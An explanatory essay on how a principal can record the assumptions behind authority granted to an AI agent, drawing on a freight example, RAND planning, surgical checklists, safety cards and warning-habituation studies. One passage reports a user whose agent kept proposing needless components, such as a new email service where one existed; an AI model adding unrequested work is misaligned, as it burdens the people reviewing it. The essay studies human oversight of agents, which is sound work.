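# Recording a Principal's Assumptions for an AI Agent: The Burden and the Risk of Rubber-Stamping

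## What it means to record a principal's assumptions, and what it costs

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by planning a series of steps and carrying them out with tools, such as a booking site or a company's email, without asking permission each time. Its principal, a term long used in law, is the person or organisation that gives it authority and on whose behalf it acts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, similarly defines a principal as a person who agrees that another person, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The grant of authority refers to both the moment when the principal lets the agent act without asking and the terms of that permission.

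Any such grant rests on beliefs that the principal mostly leaves unspoken. A planning assumption, or premise, is a belief that the principal held when granting authority and that may have affected the grant. An assumption record is a written list of these premises that the agent or a separate monitor can check against events. Military planners and government analysts have kept such lists for decades, but for AI agents the idea exists mainly in proposals.

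### A spending limit and the premises behind it

Suppose an operations manager at a firm that exports machine parts lets an AI agent rebook delayed freight for three months. The agent may spend up to $5,000 extra per shipment. The manager assumes that the customer is solvent, that the firm's insurance covers substitute carriers and that the usual port will stay open. She mentions none of this because none of it seems to be in question.

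In the seventh week the insurer renews the policy on new terms that cover only listed carriers, and the notice goes to the finance department. The next day a container misses its ship, and the agent moves it to an unlisted carrier for $3,200. The agent has broken no rule, because the job was in scope, the three months had not run out and the price was under the limit. But the manager set the limit at $5,000 because she believed the extra freight charge was the most she could lose on a bad booking. Without insurance she can also lose the cargo, so the limit no longer caps her possible loss.

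The other premises can also fail unnoticed. If the customer becomes insolvent, the agent pays to speed up delivery to someone who will never pay for the goods. If the port closes, the agent reroutes each container separately at perhaps $3,000 each. Rerouting forty costs $120,000, and by then the manager would have wanted to rethink the whole route. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, where an imagined secretary agent declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a decent reason, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students she is committed to supervising, which she could not have seen from any single refusal.

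It is hard to tell how often this happens to real users. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user reports of failed delegation by type. Agents broke explicit instructions in 863 reports (13.0%) and failed to adapt as circumstances changed in only 35 (0.5%). The small number is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because people report what they see, and when an agent keeps to its limit after a premise has failed, they see little wrong until the loss occurs.

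A human freight clerk would be in a different position. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. A clerk who had read the insurer's notice could therefore lose the authority to book that carrier, even with the budget untouched. Under a companion rule quoted in Open Casebook, a library of law-teaching texts, the agent must interpret instructions in light of the context, including circumstances of which the agent has notice. Much depends on notice. The clerk hears about the policy over lunch and knows why it matters without being told. Baum and colleagues point out that delegation between people relies on training, tacit knowledge of the organisation and discussion, none of which a principal can rely on with an AI agent. She therefore has to state what a colleague would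 have picked up.

Most proposals for written grants concentrate on what the agent may do. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the mandate (the record of what the principal has authorised) comprises goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. Someone could fill in all of those fields for the freight grant without mentioning insurance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) comes closer by defining a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that pass four tests (semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional). The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. Where the tests are uncertain, the estimated probability that an action passes all four must reach a threshold α(R), which never falls as the severity R of the action rises. "The carrier is insured" could be one of the evidentiary conditions, but only if somebody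 had thought to include it.

### The life of a record

That thinking is needed for elicitation, which means getting the principal to state assumptions by asking questions, providing a form, or offering a draft to confirm. It takes concentration and is probably the hardest thinking in the whole process, since people don't easily see what they take for granted. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set out a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. They observed that an organisation rarely writes down all its important assumptions. When they applied the method to a draft of Army doctrine, they read the documents, interviewed the drafters and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. An assumption counted as important only if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. Among the examples they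 published, only the implicit ones arguably met that test.

One exercise in one army is weak evidence, but the freight manager would probably behave the same way. If someone simply asked her for her assumptions, she might well talk about freight prices. RAND's planners had a better method, which was to start from the choices in a plan and ask what about the world would make each one sensible. Asking "Why $5,000 and not $500?" would bring up the insurance quite quickly. Elicitation can still miss assumptions. Dewar, in a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, imagines someone who plans a romantic dinner and never wonders whether the guest can eat seafood, which a single question would have settled. He also concedes that no planner can hope to identify every way a plan could fail.

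Next someone has to write the assumptions down. *The AQuA Book* (2025), guidance from Britain's Government Analysis Function on the quality of official analysis, asks for an "assumptions log" that describes each assumption, quantifies its effect and reliability, and gives the date, the reason, who made it and who signed it off. An AI agent also needs a tripwire, which is an observable sign, fixed in advance, that the assumption may have failed and that the agent should stop or ask. RAND calls much the same thing a "signpost". For the freight grant, the working part of the record might look like this.

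| Premise | Tripwire | What the agent then does |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is solvent | An invoice goes 30 days overdue, or a court publishes an insolvency notice | Stops paying for faster delivery to that customer and asks |
| Insurance covers substitute carriers | The insurer changes the policy, or a carrier is missing from its list | Books only carriers on the list until the manager replies |
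| The usual port stays open | The port authority announces a closure of more than 48 hours | Holds new bookings and sends the manager an estimate of the total cost |

Filling in three rows takes perhaps half an hour, most of it spent on the middle column. Vague wording wastes that time, because the agent can't check a statement like "insurance is in order". Recording too many assumptions wastes it too. Dewar and colleagues declined to set a maximum for an organisation's important assumptions but remarked that "2,000 is clearly too many".

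Confirmation takes time, because the principal, or someone with the standing to do it, has to read the record and vouch for it. This is the principal's chance to catch a gap between what she meant and what the agent took in. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* names that gap as one of the first places where delegation can fail. The reading can be hard work. A user in *Babysitting AI Agents* complained of spending a long time on an agent's plan because the agent kept proposing needless components, among them a new email service where one already existed. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, warn that detail meant to build shared understanding becomes counterproductive once instructing the agent is a burden or reviewing its output is too taxing. The principal may then be tempted to rubber-stamp the record, which means approving it without the examination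 that approval is supposed to show. People who face a stream of requests tend to approve them by habit.

Once the assumptions are recorded, somebody has to keep comparing them with events. If an AI agent does this, the principal mostly has to set up its access to the ledger, the port's announcements, and the mailbox where the insurer writes. Monitoring usually fails because nobody does it. In *The Joker Is Wild*, a critique of American military doctrine, the retired brigadier general Marshall (2011) warned that the doctrine treated assumptions as mainly a matter for planning, so staffs might stop managing them once they had written the plan. He suggested an untested tracking matrix that rates each assumption on, among other things, how critical it is, how far a small change in conditions would shift the outcome, and how soon an answer is due (immediately, within 24 hours, within 48, or later).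 The problem in the freight record is simpler. The insurer's notice went to finance, so the agent cannot check the second row of the table unless someone connects it to that mailbox.

Every alarm interrupts the manager, and a false one also makes the manager pay less attention to the next. If the agent raised an alarm whenever the port had a few hours of fog, the manager would soon stop opening them. With a high threshold, though, the agent keeps booking after the premise has become false.

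Responding is the step that takes the principal's judgment, and sometimes money. She may need to find another insurer, tell the customer the goods will be late, or withdraw the grant. In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain (2026) proposes a way to keep the effort small. Each premise has a status: draft, contested, committed or rejected. The system blocks a consequential action until every premise whose truth decides the action is committed, or until the human expert overrides the block and the system logs the risk. When it blocks an action, the expert sees only the premise in doubt, the evidence against it, what changes if it is false, and one or two options. Jain has not tested the design, though he lists predictions that a trial could check. Its weak point may be the override, which a busy manager can come to use by habit.

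The last step is updating. After the insurer's notice the old entry is wrong, and the manager or the agent must correct it, date it and reconsider the $5,000. Updating also adds premises. Baum and colleagues expect a principal to discover commitments she never stated when she inspects what the agent did. In RAND's method an important assumption stays on the list for the next planning cycle unless events overtake it, so each cycle leaves more to read. If nobody updates the list, people lose track of the premises. Dewar describes organisations that carried out a plan successfully and then forgot the assumptions that had made it work, which by then had become an unstated part of standard procedure.

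### Three ways to miss a failed premise

A failed assumption can cause harm because nobody thought of it, because somebody wrote it down and nobody read it, or because somebody noticed the failure and did nothing. These cases look alike from outside because in each one the agent books an uninsured carrier and the cargo is lost at sea.

These failures call for different repairs, though. If the manager never thought about insurance, a better question at the start might have helped, but a stricter sign-off would not. If the premise sat unread in row 40 of a spreadsheet, more questions would have made things worse by adding rows, while a shorter list or an automatic check against the insurer's list would have helped. And if finance saw the notice and assumed that operations knew, the record should have named someone with the duty to act and given that person a fallback.

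The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a grim example of failing to act after an assumption proves false. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions a fatal oversight*, American decision makers did not react promptly even when it was clear that the Iraqi government had collapsed. The article quotes a history of the war by Gordon and Trainor, who found that the plan relied heavily on existing Iraqi police and soldiers for security afterwards, with no discussion of a fallback. The slow reaction therefore stemmed partly from the planning, because people who have never asked what they would do if an assumption failed have no response ready when it does.

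### When a record does harm

A perfunctory record satisfies the requirement to have a record but would not help anyone notice a violated premise. It can be worse than no record, because it can replace real checks. Suppose the freight manager signs a form with the line "insurance: confirmed" without looking at the policy. Finance sees the signature and drops its own check on carriers. The agent would otherwise have asked before using an unfamiliar carrier, but it finds the premise marked as settled and books. Without the form, either finance or the agent might have caught a problem with the insurance.

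Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, written for British government analysts, warns that if a log is inadequate or omits important assumptions, uncertainties can go unmanaged and, at worst, drastically affect the results "without anybody realising it". The guide does not compare a bad log with having none. The argument that a bad log is worse than none depends on others relying on it. If nobody else trusts a perfunctory log, it does little more than waste the manager's time, but the harm grows with the number of people and systems that are less careful because of it. On the related question of responsibility, Baum and colleagues hold that a principal who merely goes through the motions of setting terms and keeping logs has not exercised oversight or met her obligation.

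### The dispute over how much to ask

People who agree about these dangers still disagree about how much a principal should write. Some want fuller records. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) calls for a written delegation policy with explicit stop conditions, tiers of permitted action, and rules on which sources the agent may trust and how long it may keep what it learns. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to err on the side of inclusion, because the most dangerous premises are judgments that an organisation has come to treat as facts. Others want only a few entries. American joint doctrine, as quoted by Small Wars Journal, requires an assumption to be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue", and Jain would question the expert only about premises that could change the decision, since every challenge takes attention and should be worth it. A third option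 is to leave the principal alone and let the agent infer the premises. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a user who wants papers by "Peter Clark", where the agent could pick the Peter Clark in the user's own field instead of asking which one. A freight agent might likewise read the insurance policy and infer that cover matters. Because an agent might also infer wrongly, Bansal and colleagues suggest making inferred preferences and constraints visible to the user, which still leaves the principal with something to read. Baum and colleagues would have the principal write down what she can and revise it after each inspection, because they think demanding a complete list would be self-defeating.

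## Checklists before a task: operating theatres and building sites

Trials could settle part of this dispute, and hospitals have run some. For well over a decade, surgical teams in many countries have used a World Health Organization checklist that requires them to stop and confirm things everyone present already takes for granted, starting with the patient's identity. Many Australian building workers complete what looks like a similar check, on a card, before they start a job. Researchers have observed both groups and compared what people ticked with what they did.

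### Three pauses in an operation

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) describe the 19-item checklist they designed from WHO guidelines. The team goes through it aloud at three points in the operation. Some items test a premise, while others remind people to do a job or make them talk through a plan. The table groups the items roughly by these types.

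| Pause | Premises the team confirms | Tasks and plans it goes over |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia (at least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional) | The patient has verified her identity, the site, the procedure and her consent; everyone knows of any known allergy; the oxygen monitor works | Marking the site; assessing the airway; preparing for heavy blood loss |
| Time out, before the first cut (the whole team) | Identity, site and procedure again; the scans on display belong to this patient; the instruments are sterile | Introductions by name and role; difficult steps, duration and expected blood loss; antibiotics within the past hour |
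| Sign out, before the patient leaves the theatre (a nurse leads) | The counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete; the specimen carries the right name | The name of the procedure for the record; faulty equipment; concerns about recovery |

The patient is fairly literally the principal here. She has authorised one procedure on one part of her body, and in a few minutes she won't be able to answer questions. So at the sign in, staff check whether she has verified the essentials herself, and at the time out, when only they can answer, they confirm identity, site and procedure again. All three are load-bearing assumptions, meaning that if any of them is false, she no longer wants the operation done.

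The allergy item serves a different purpose, which is to check whether everyone on the team is aware of any known allergy. It can catch the case where the ward nurse knows about a penicillin allergy and the anaesthetist doesn't, though not an allergy that nobody has discovered. A similar failure occurred when the freight manager's insurance notice reached the finance department and went no further.

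Antibiotics and sponge counts, by contrast, help the patient even when everything the surgical team believes about her is correct, so a checklist can save lives without exposing a false assumption.

### Eight hospitals, then Ontario

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist between October 2007 and September 2008 in eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. They first collected data on 3,733 patients aged 16 or over having non-cardiac surgery. The hospitals then took between a week and a month to introduce the checklist, and the researchers followed 3,955 more patients in the same theatres. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or about seven fewer deaths per thousand patients. The share of patients with any major complication, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

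Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a far larger before-and-after comparison in Ontario, where the province had required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist. The study covered about 109,000 patients before and 106,000 after, the largest sample among the 13 studies in a systematic review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024). The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but either change could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of death was 0.80 to 1.03, which is compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of dying but not with the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

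### Why the results differ

In a before-and-after study, the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime can be mistaken for effects of the checklist. Haynes and colleagues kept the whole study under a year for this reason. They also showed that the result held when any one hospital was left out and did not depend on whether a data collector was in the room. They could not rule out the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know they are being studied.

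The hospital-by-hospital figures give another reason for caution. The researchers tracked six safety steps, and one hospital in a high-income country was carrying out all six for 94.1% of its patients before adopting the checklist. Afterwards the figure was 94.2%, yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have caused the fall, but the researchers could not measure how often those took place, and complications may have been falling anyway.

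But the Ontario study has the same basic design, so weak design can't by itself explain why one study found a large effect and the other did not. Different starting points probably explain some of the gap. In the four high-income hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. The largest drop in complications, from 21.4% to 5.5%, came at a poorer hospital where the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%. A hospital that already gives antibiotics on time has much less to gain. Still, complications also fell in the high-income hospitals, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Ontario's much lower starting complication rate suggests that Urbach and colleagues counted different complications, included less serious operations, or both.

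The antibiotics also make it harder to judge how much checking premises helped. Across the eight hospitals, surgical wound infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%, a large drop next to the four-point fall in all complications. Much of the measured benefit may therefore come from teams doing a task they had been neglecting. Haynes and colleagues did not list operations on the wrong patient or the wrong site among their outcomes, so their study does not directly measure how many false premises the checklist caught.

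Random assignment better separates the checklist's effect from general improvement over time. Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Groups of surgical staff adopted the checklist one after another in random order, so those still waiting served as controls for those who had started. Complications fell and patients went home sooner, though deaths did not clearly fall across the two hospitals combined. This is the best evidence that the checklist itself has an effect, but the trial covered only two hospitals, the staff knew when they had started using the checklist, and the researchers identified complications from routine diagnosis codes.

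Reviews leave the question fairly open. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) covers 25 studies, whose results are as mixed as the title suggests. In one study of 6,935 American operations, the death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%. The same study counted wound infections in seven kinds of surgery and found a significant fall only in colorectal surgery, from 24.1% to 11.5%. With seven comparisons, one may well be significant by chance. The 2024 review covers 13 studies, but none is a randomised trial, so Haugen's is missing.

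How a hospital adopts the checklist may matter too. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, backing from management, training for staff, a visit from the main investigators and a checklist adapted to its routine. A government requirement doesn't guarantee any of that. A hospital can comply by reporting that it uses a checklist, even if little changes in the theatre.

### Ticked and done

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot* (2025) compares video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. Staff completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. The teams still held a sign in and a time out in every operation and a sign out in 80%, and on average about three quarters of the people in the room stopped what they were doing. A manager who checked only whether the team had held its time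 out would therefore have missed the skipped items. The recordings come from a single theatre, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The gap also appears elsewhere. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using the checklist was standard practice. But Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, had trained staff watch 854 operations in ten hospitals and found that compliance fell short. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, attributed teams' poor execution of individual items at a children's hospital to the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

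That hospital then tried to improve adherence. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014) describes the changes, and ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation, summarises them. People had expected the surgeon to run the checklist, but nobody had specified what that involved. Staff adapted the checklist to the hospital's needs, agreed on what each item meant and fixed a standard way of running it. Over two years of this work, adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations.

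It is harder to establish whether skipping items harms patients. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) reviewed the records of 25,513 adults to see whether any benefit came from completing the checklist or merely from greater awareness of safety. Deaths fell after the checklist was introduced, but the benefit was mainly among patients whose checklist staff had fully completed. Patients with a partly completed checklist showed no clear benefit.

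Nobody assigned completion at random, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears that ticking without doing explains the disappointing results. Staff have less time for a checklist in an emergency, and emergency patients die more often anyway. A patient who dies during surgery can't have a normal sign out. Careful teams probably finish their checklists and also do many other things well. Statistical adjustment can remove only recorded differences, and the completion figures themselves come from records that the video study gives good reason to distrust. Partial completion also can't fully explain the Ontario results, because even in the successful eight-hospital study only 56.7% of patients received all six tracked steps once the checklist was in use.

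Periop Leader, a trade publication for managers of operating theatres, reports on 591 operations, 110 of which had a delay, mostly because equipment was missing or broken. Adherence to the checklist items was almost identical with a delay (96.3%) and without one (95.6%). Fidelity, meaning that the team completed the items purposefully, was lower in the delayed operations, at 77.1% against 80.5%. The difference in fidelity is small and a delay is a minor harm, but adherence alone would not have shown that the checks were done less purposefully in the delayed operations.

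The other finding is closer to the purpose of an assumption record. ECRI (2016) summarises a study of "good catches", events that could have harmed a patient but didn't because of luck or a timely intervention. At a 278-bed children's hospital, adherence to the pre-incision checklist rose from 30% in 2011 to 95% in 2015, and good catches became more frequent. Staff who take a checklist seriously may also report more of what they catch, which could explain some of the increase.

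### Cards on a building site

Construction and mining firms ask workers to do a more solitary check. Before a task, the worker fills in a card, usually called a "Take 5", with yes-or-no questions and a space to list hazards and the precaution, or "control", for each. Pilbara Ports' *Take Five Personal Risk Assessment*, a current card from an Australian port operator, includes the line "I have the correct PPE for the task" (personal protective equipment), so the worker has to already know which equipment is correct.

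*Should We Cut the Cards* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) reports a trial of these cards on an Australian infrastructure project with about 80 workers, 30 to 40 of them on site each day. Workers had been handing in about 100 cards a month, although a strict reading of the site's policies called for more than 2,000. After three months of observation, managers ran an intensive phase in which workers agreed to fill in at least three cards a day. The cards then became optional, then forbidden, then optional again. The daily average was 101 cards in the intensive phase, and 8.7 and 11.0 in the two optional phases. If a card takes five minutes, as workers took the name to imply, 101 cards take more than eight hours of work a day.

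Havinga and colleagues examined five ways the cards might help. Planning was the one that managers and workers mostly believed in. For a card to improve a plan, someone has to fill it in after seeing the site and before starting work. Most workers instead filled in their cards ahead of time, often in batches, and the researchers saw cards in the canteen with future dates on them. A few workers wrote theirs after the job. Sometimes one person wrote the cards for a whole crew while the others did something else. The researchers never saw anyone change a plan because of a card, though they did see people change plans after looking at the site or because of something a colleague said.

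A card might still make a worker more alert for the rest of the shift. To test this, the researchers counted about 40 behaviours and found no difference between the phases. This test is the weakest part of the study and could have missed a modest gain in alertness. The researchers sorted the counts into bands so broad that a behaviour seen six times was grouped with one seen twenty times. Several of the behaviours, such as eating ice cream and calling a colleague "bro", have little to do with noticing hazards.

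They claim less about education, because the phases were short and the site had few novices. Experienced workers said they had learned from mentors. One man jokingly offered to fill in a card blind. The cards also give no feedback, so a worker who overlooks a hazard learns nothing from the omission.

Managers might also have used the cards to spot hazards across the site, but nobody there read them systematically. The cards would have been poor data anyway, because workers listed hazards that weren't present and left out precautions they did take. Workers also disagreed about what counted as a hazard, for example whether certain tools posed a fire risk.

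The last possible use of the cards was to show that the firm and its workers had taken due care. They did serve this purpose, though workers mostly used them to protect themselves. While managers had forbidden the cards, a crew with a risky and unfamiliar job filled them in anyway, to "cover their ass". Management's count for that phase was zero, so this official figure was also wrong. Accident investigators do look at the cards. Workers told the researchers that after an accident people commonly check or update a card, or even write one from scratch, and sometimes rearrange the scene to match it.

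No worker in the trial thought a card was making them safer on the job at hand. They thought it would help novices, or people doing something more dangerous. But the people doing more dangerous work, such as in confined spaces, didn't find it helpful either. Havinga and colleagues call this the "Not for Me" effect, and it may explain how a practice can keep general support when hardly anyone thinks it helps them.

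They conclude that there is no plausible mechanism by which the cards improve safety. That is a strong claim to rest mainly on one site, without a comparison of accident rates. They also describe the intensive phase as close to ideal conditions, which is hard to accept fully because people required to write three cards a day may fill them in in batches, whereas the workers thought a card made most sense for an unfamiliar job. The optional phases partly answer this objection, because people then wrote only about ten cards a day, by choice, and still nobody visibly changed a plan because of one.

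### What a second person adds

The Take 5 may have started as a conversation. Havinga and colleagues, who admit that the history is patchy, trace one of its precursors to the mines of Quebec. There, a supervisor visited each pair of workers, checked their workplace, discussed a safety topic with them and left them a card that he had filled in himself. The modern version keeps the card but not the supervisor's visit.

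In an operating theatre, somebody else hears the answer and can contradict it. This works best if that person knows something the team doesn't. *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged* covers 484 checks before children's anaesthesia and looks at six items that a parent could answer, such as the child's weight and allergies. Staff typically went through five of the six items when a parent was present, but only two when no parent was there. The gap is large, though other things may also have differed when parents were absent.

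It also helps to make a particular person responsible for each question. Mehr Jain and colleagues assigned checklist items to specific members of the surgical team and gave them a memory aid. The share of items completed rose from 27% in 45 operations to 77% in 59 later ones. The team also received training and a revised checklist, so it is unclear how much assigning the items contributed.

The two practices also differ in timing and wording. The time out comes just before the cut, with the patient on the table, and a colleague might notice a wrong answer to "which knee?" Workers could fill in a Take 5 card days ahead because its questions were so general that the answers would be the same at any site. The card's main reader is an investigator after an accident, so the worker has an incentive to write what will look good later.

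None of these studies compares the same questions spoken in a team and answered alone in writing, so some other difference between surgery and construction may matter more. Speaking a checklist aloud also does not guarantee that people use it properly. The team on the video spoke its checklist and still skipped half of it, and people pay less attention to any prompt that they hear several times a day.

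The freight manager's assumption record could resemble either practice. If she signs it alone at the start of the three months, "insurance covers substitute carriers" is about as useful as a card with next week's date on it. Just before booking an unfamiliar carrier, the agent could instead ask the person in finance who holds the policy whether that carrier is on the insurer's list. That is much closer to a time out, but more disruptive, because a surgical team is already in the room, while the agent would have to interrupt someone who is busy with other work.

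## Consent screens and security warnings

If the agent asked finance about every unfamiliar carrier, someone there might soon start saying yes without opening the insurer's list. Computer users have answered requests like this for decades, in licence agreements, app permissions, browser warnings and cookie banners, and people who work with AI coding agents now get many similar ones. Because software can log every click, researchers have collected far more of these decisions than anyone could observe in an operating theatre.

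### Agreeing without reading

Many people accept terms and policies without starting to read them. In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop, and 74% chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. According to Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, the participants were undergraduates in a communications class, and the terms of service required them to give up their first-born child. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed this clause and another about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency.

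The students had little to lose, though. No court would enforce the clause about the child, and students introduced to a new website in class may assume that somebody has vetted it. They might read more carefully if more were at stake, but a click on "I agree" is still poor evidence that anyone has read the text.

The wording of a request also affects the answer. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, although social psychologists had found that polite requests win more agreement. Böhme and Köpsell infer that people have grown used to licence agreements they must accept to continue, and blindly accept whatever resembles one. But a button that presents consent as voluntary also makes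 it clear that people can refuse, which could lower consent even among careful readers.

Phone permissions are much shorter than terms of service, but people still overlook them. In 2011, Android phones listed what an app would be able to do before installing it, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. Of the 24 observed users whose attention the researchers could classify, 4 looked at the list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it was there. Two of those last 10 had never read the page because they mistook it for legal terms.

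Some of this inattention came with experience. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. One woman had worried about apps that asked for her location, until so many asked that she stopped worrying. About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning, so users could learn almost nothing about an app's risk from the mere appearance of a warning.

Reading the list would not always have helped. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions meant, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and 53% of the answers contained at least one correct option. But the screen also misled people. It put the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly said that this permission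 let an app place calls, and 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

### How fast attention falls

The woman who stopped worrying about her location may have experienced habituation, in which people pay less attention to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. A common explanation is that the brain builds a model of what it has seen, compares each new sight with the model, and responds less when they match. People habituate without noticing, so reminding them to concentrate probably won't prevent it.

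In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed 15 people over five days to see whether their attention to repeated warnings recovered overnight. Each day the participants lay in a brain scanner and saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with other images, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. On average, their eyes rested on 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. The average rose overnight by only about 0.37, which by a rough calculation is half of the drop caused by the previous day's repetitions. The brain scans showed recovery on the second, third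 and fourth days but no clear recovery on the fifth.

*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports a five-day experiment in which half of the warnings looked the same every time. The others were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance changed. They gained a symbol, turned red, jiggled or zoomed in. Attention to the polymorphic warnings fell more slowly, and this advantage lasted through the five days.

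A person in a scanner has nothing to protect, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 102 students on their own phones. Every weekday the students installed and ranked three apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and quizzed them to check that they knew this list. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day, about a third of which contained a forbidden permission.

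Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students who saw an unchanging warning rejected 55%, and those whose warning kept changing rejected 76%. Since everyone had passed the quiz on the rules, ignorance can't easily explain these declines.

Habituation may not be the whole explanation either. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have reasonably concluded that the warnings were empty. The researchers reply that this was true of both groups, yet the group with changing warnings did much better. That is good evidence that a warning's appearance matters, but students in both groups could still have learned that the apps were harmless. Some may also have stopped caring because they had to install three apps every day before they could finish.

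People can also miss new content in a familiar-looking dialog. Vance and colleagues summarise two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and others. In one, only 14% of people immediately noticed that a dialog's text had changed after they had seen it many times in quick succession. In the other, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. If the freight manager had to confirm her three premises every Monday, by the seventh week she could easily miss that the insurance row now mentioned listed carriers. The agent would do better to show her only the row that had changed.

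Varying the colour of the agent's messages might keep the principal's attention for longer, but it would not make the messages more useful. If she gets 40 messages a week and only one matters, she would also spend more time on the 39 that don't.

### Warnings that people heed

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to real users. For five of the six kinds of warning, most users turned back. This contrasts with the evidence so far, which suggests that people will eventually click through anything. The table shows the share of users who ignored each kind of warning and went on to the site.

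| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory studies mostly found worse results, partly because of the laboratory setting. In one, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. The browser data, however, come only from people who agreed to share usage statistics, and the Firefox figure for SSL warnings comes from people testing a pre-release version. Anyone who left also counted as a success, including people scared away from a safe site.

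Rarity probably explains part of the difference from the phone experiment. Chrome recorded about 6 million malware warnings on 2.1 million installations in roughly a month, or about three for each installation that showed any. The students saw that many in a day. But Chrome's users ignored SSL warnings three times as often as malware warnings, even though the same calculation gives only about four SSL warnings per installation. Rarity also has a drawback, because people who seldom find anything wrong tend to miss problems when they do occur.

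A more likely reason for that gap is that the malware warning was nearly always right, because Google's list of dangerous sites contained very few errors. An SSL warning often meant only that somebody had set up a server badly. An earlier study found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false SSL warning, so someone who ignores one on a site she knows may be right to do so.

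Clarity also mattered. Chrome stated the specific SSL problem in the main text of its warning, and users responded differently to different problems. They ignored 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer (the body that vouches for the site's identity), compared with 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Untrusted-issuer warnings were also the most common and the ones users dismissed fastest, which is consistent with habituation. Firefox kept the details out of its main warning, and the type of problem made little difference among users who had already decided to add an exception. Hardly anyone in either browser opened the links to further explanation, so any fact that should change the decision has to be in the message itself.

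Extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's users bypassed malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one. The number of clicks therefore may not explain why Chrome's users also bypassed SSL warnings more often, where Chrome required one click and Firefox three. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on an SSL warning, about 85% made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they must. An "Are you sure?" button on the manager's override would therefore probably add little protection.

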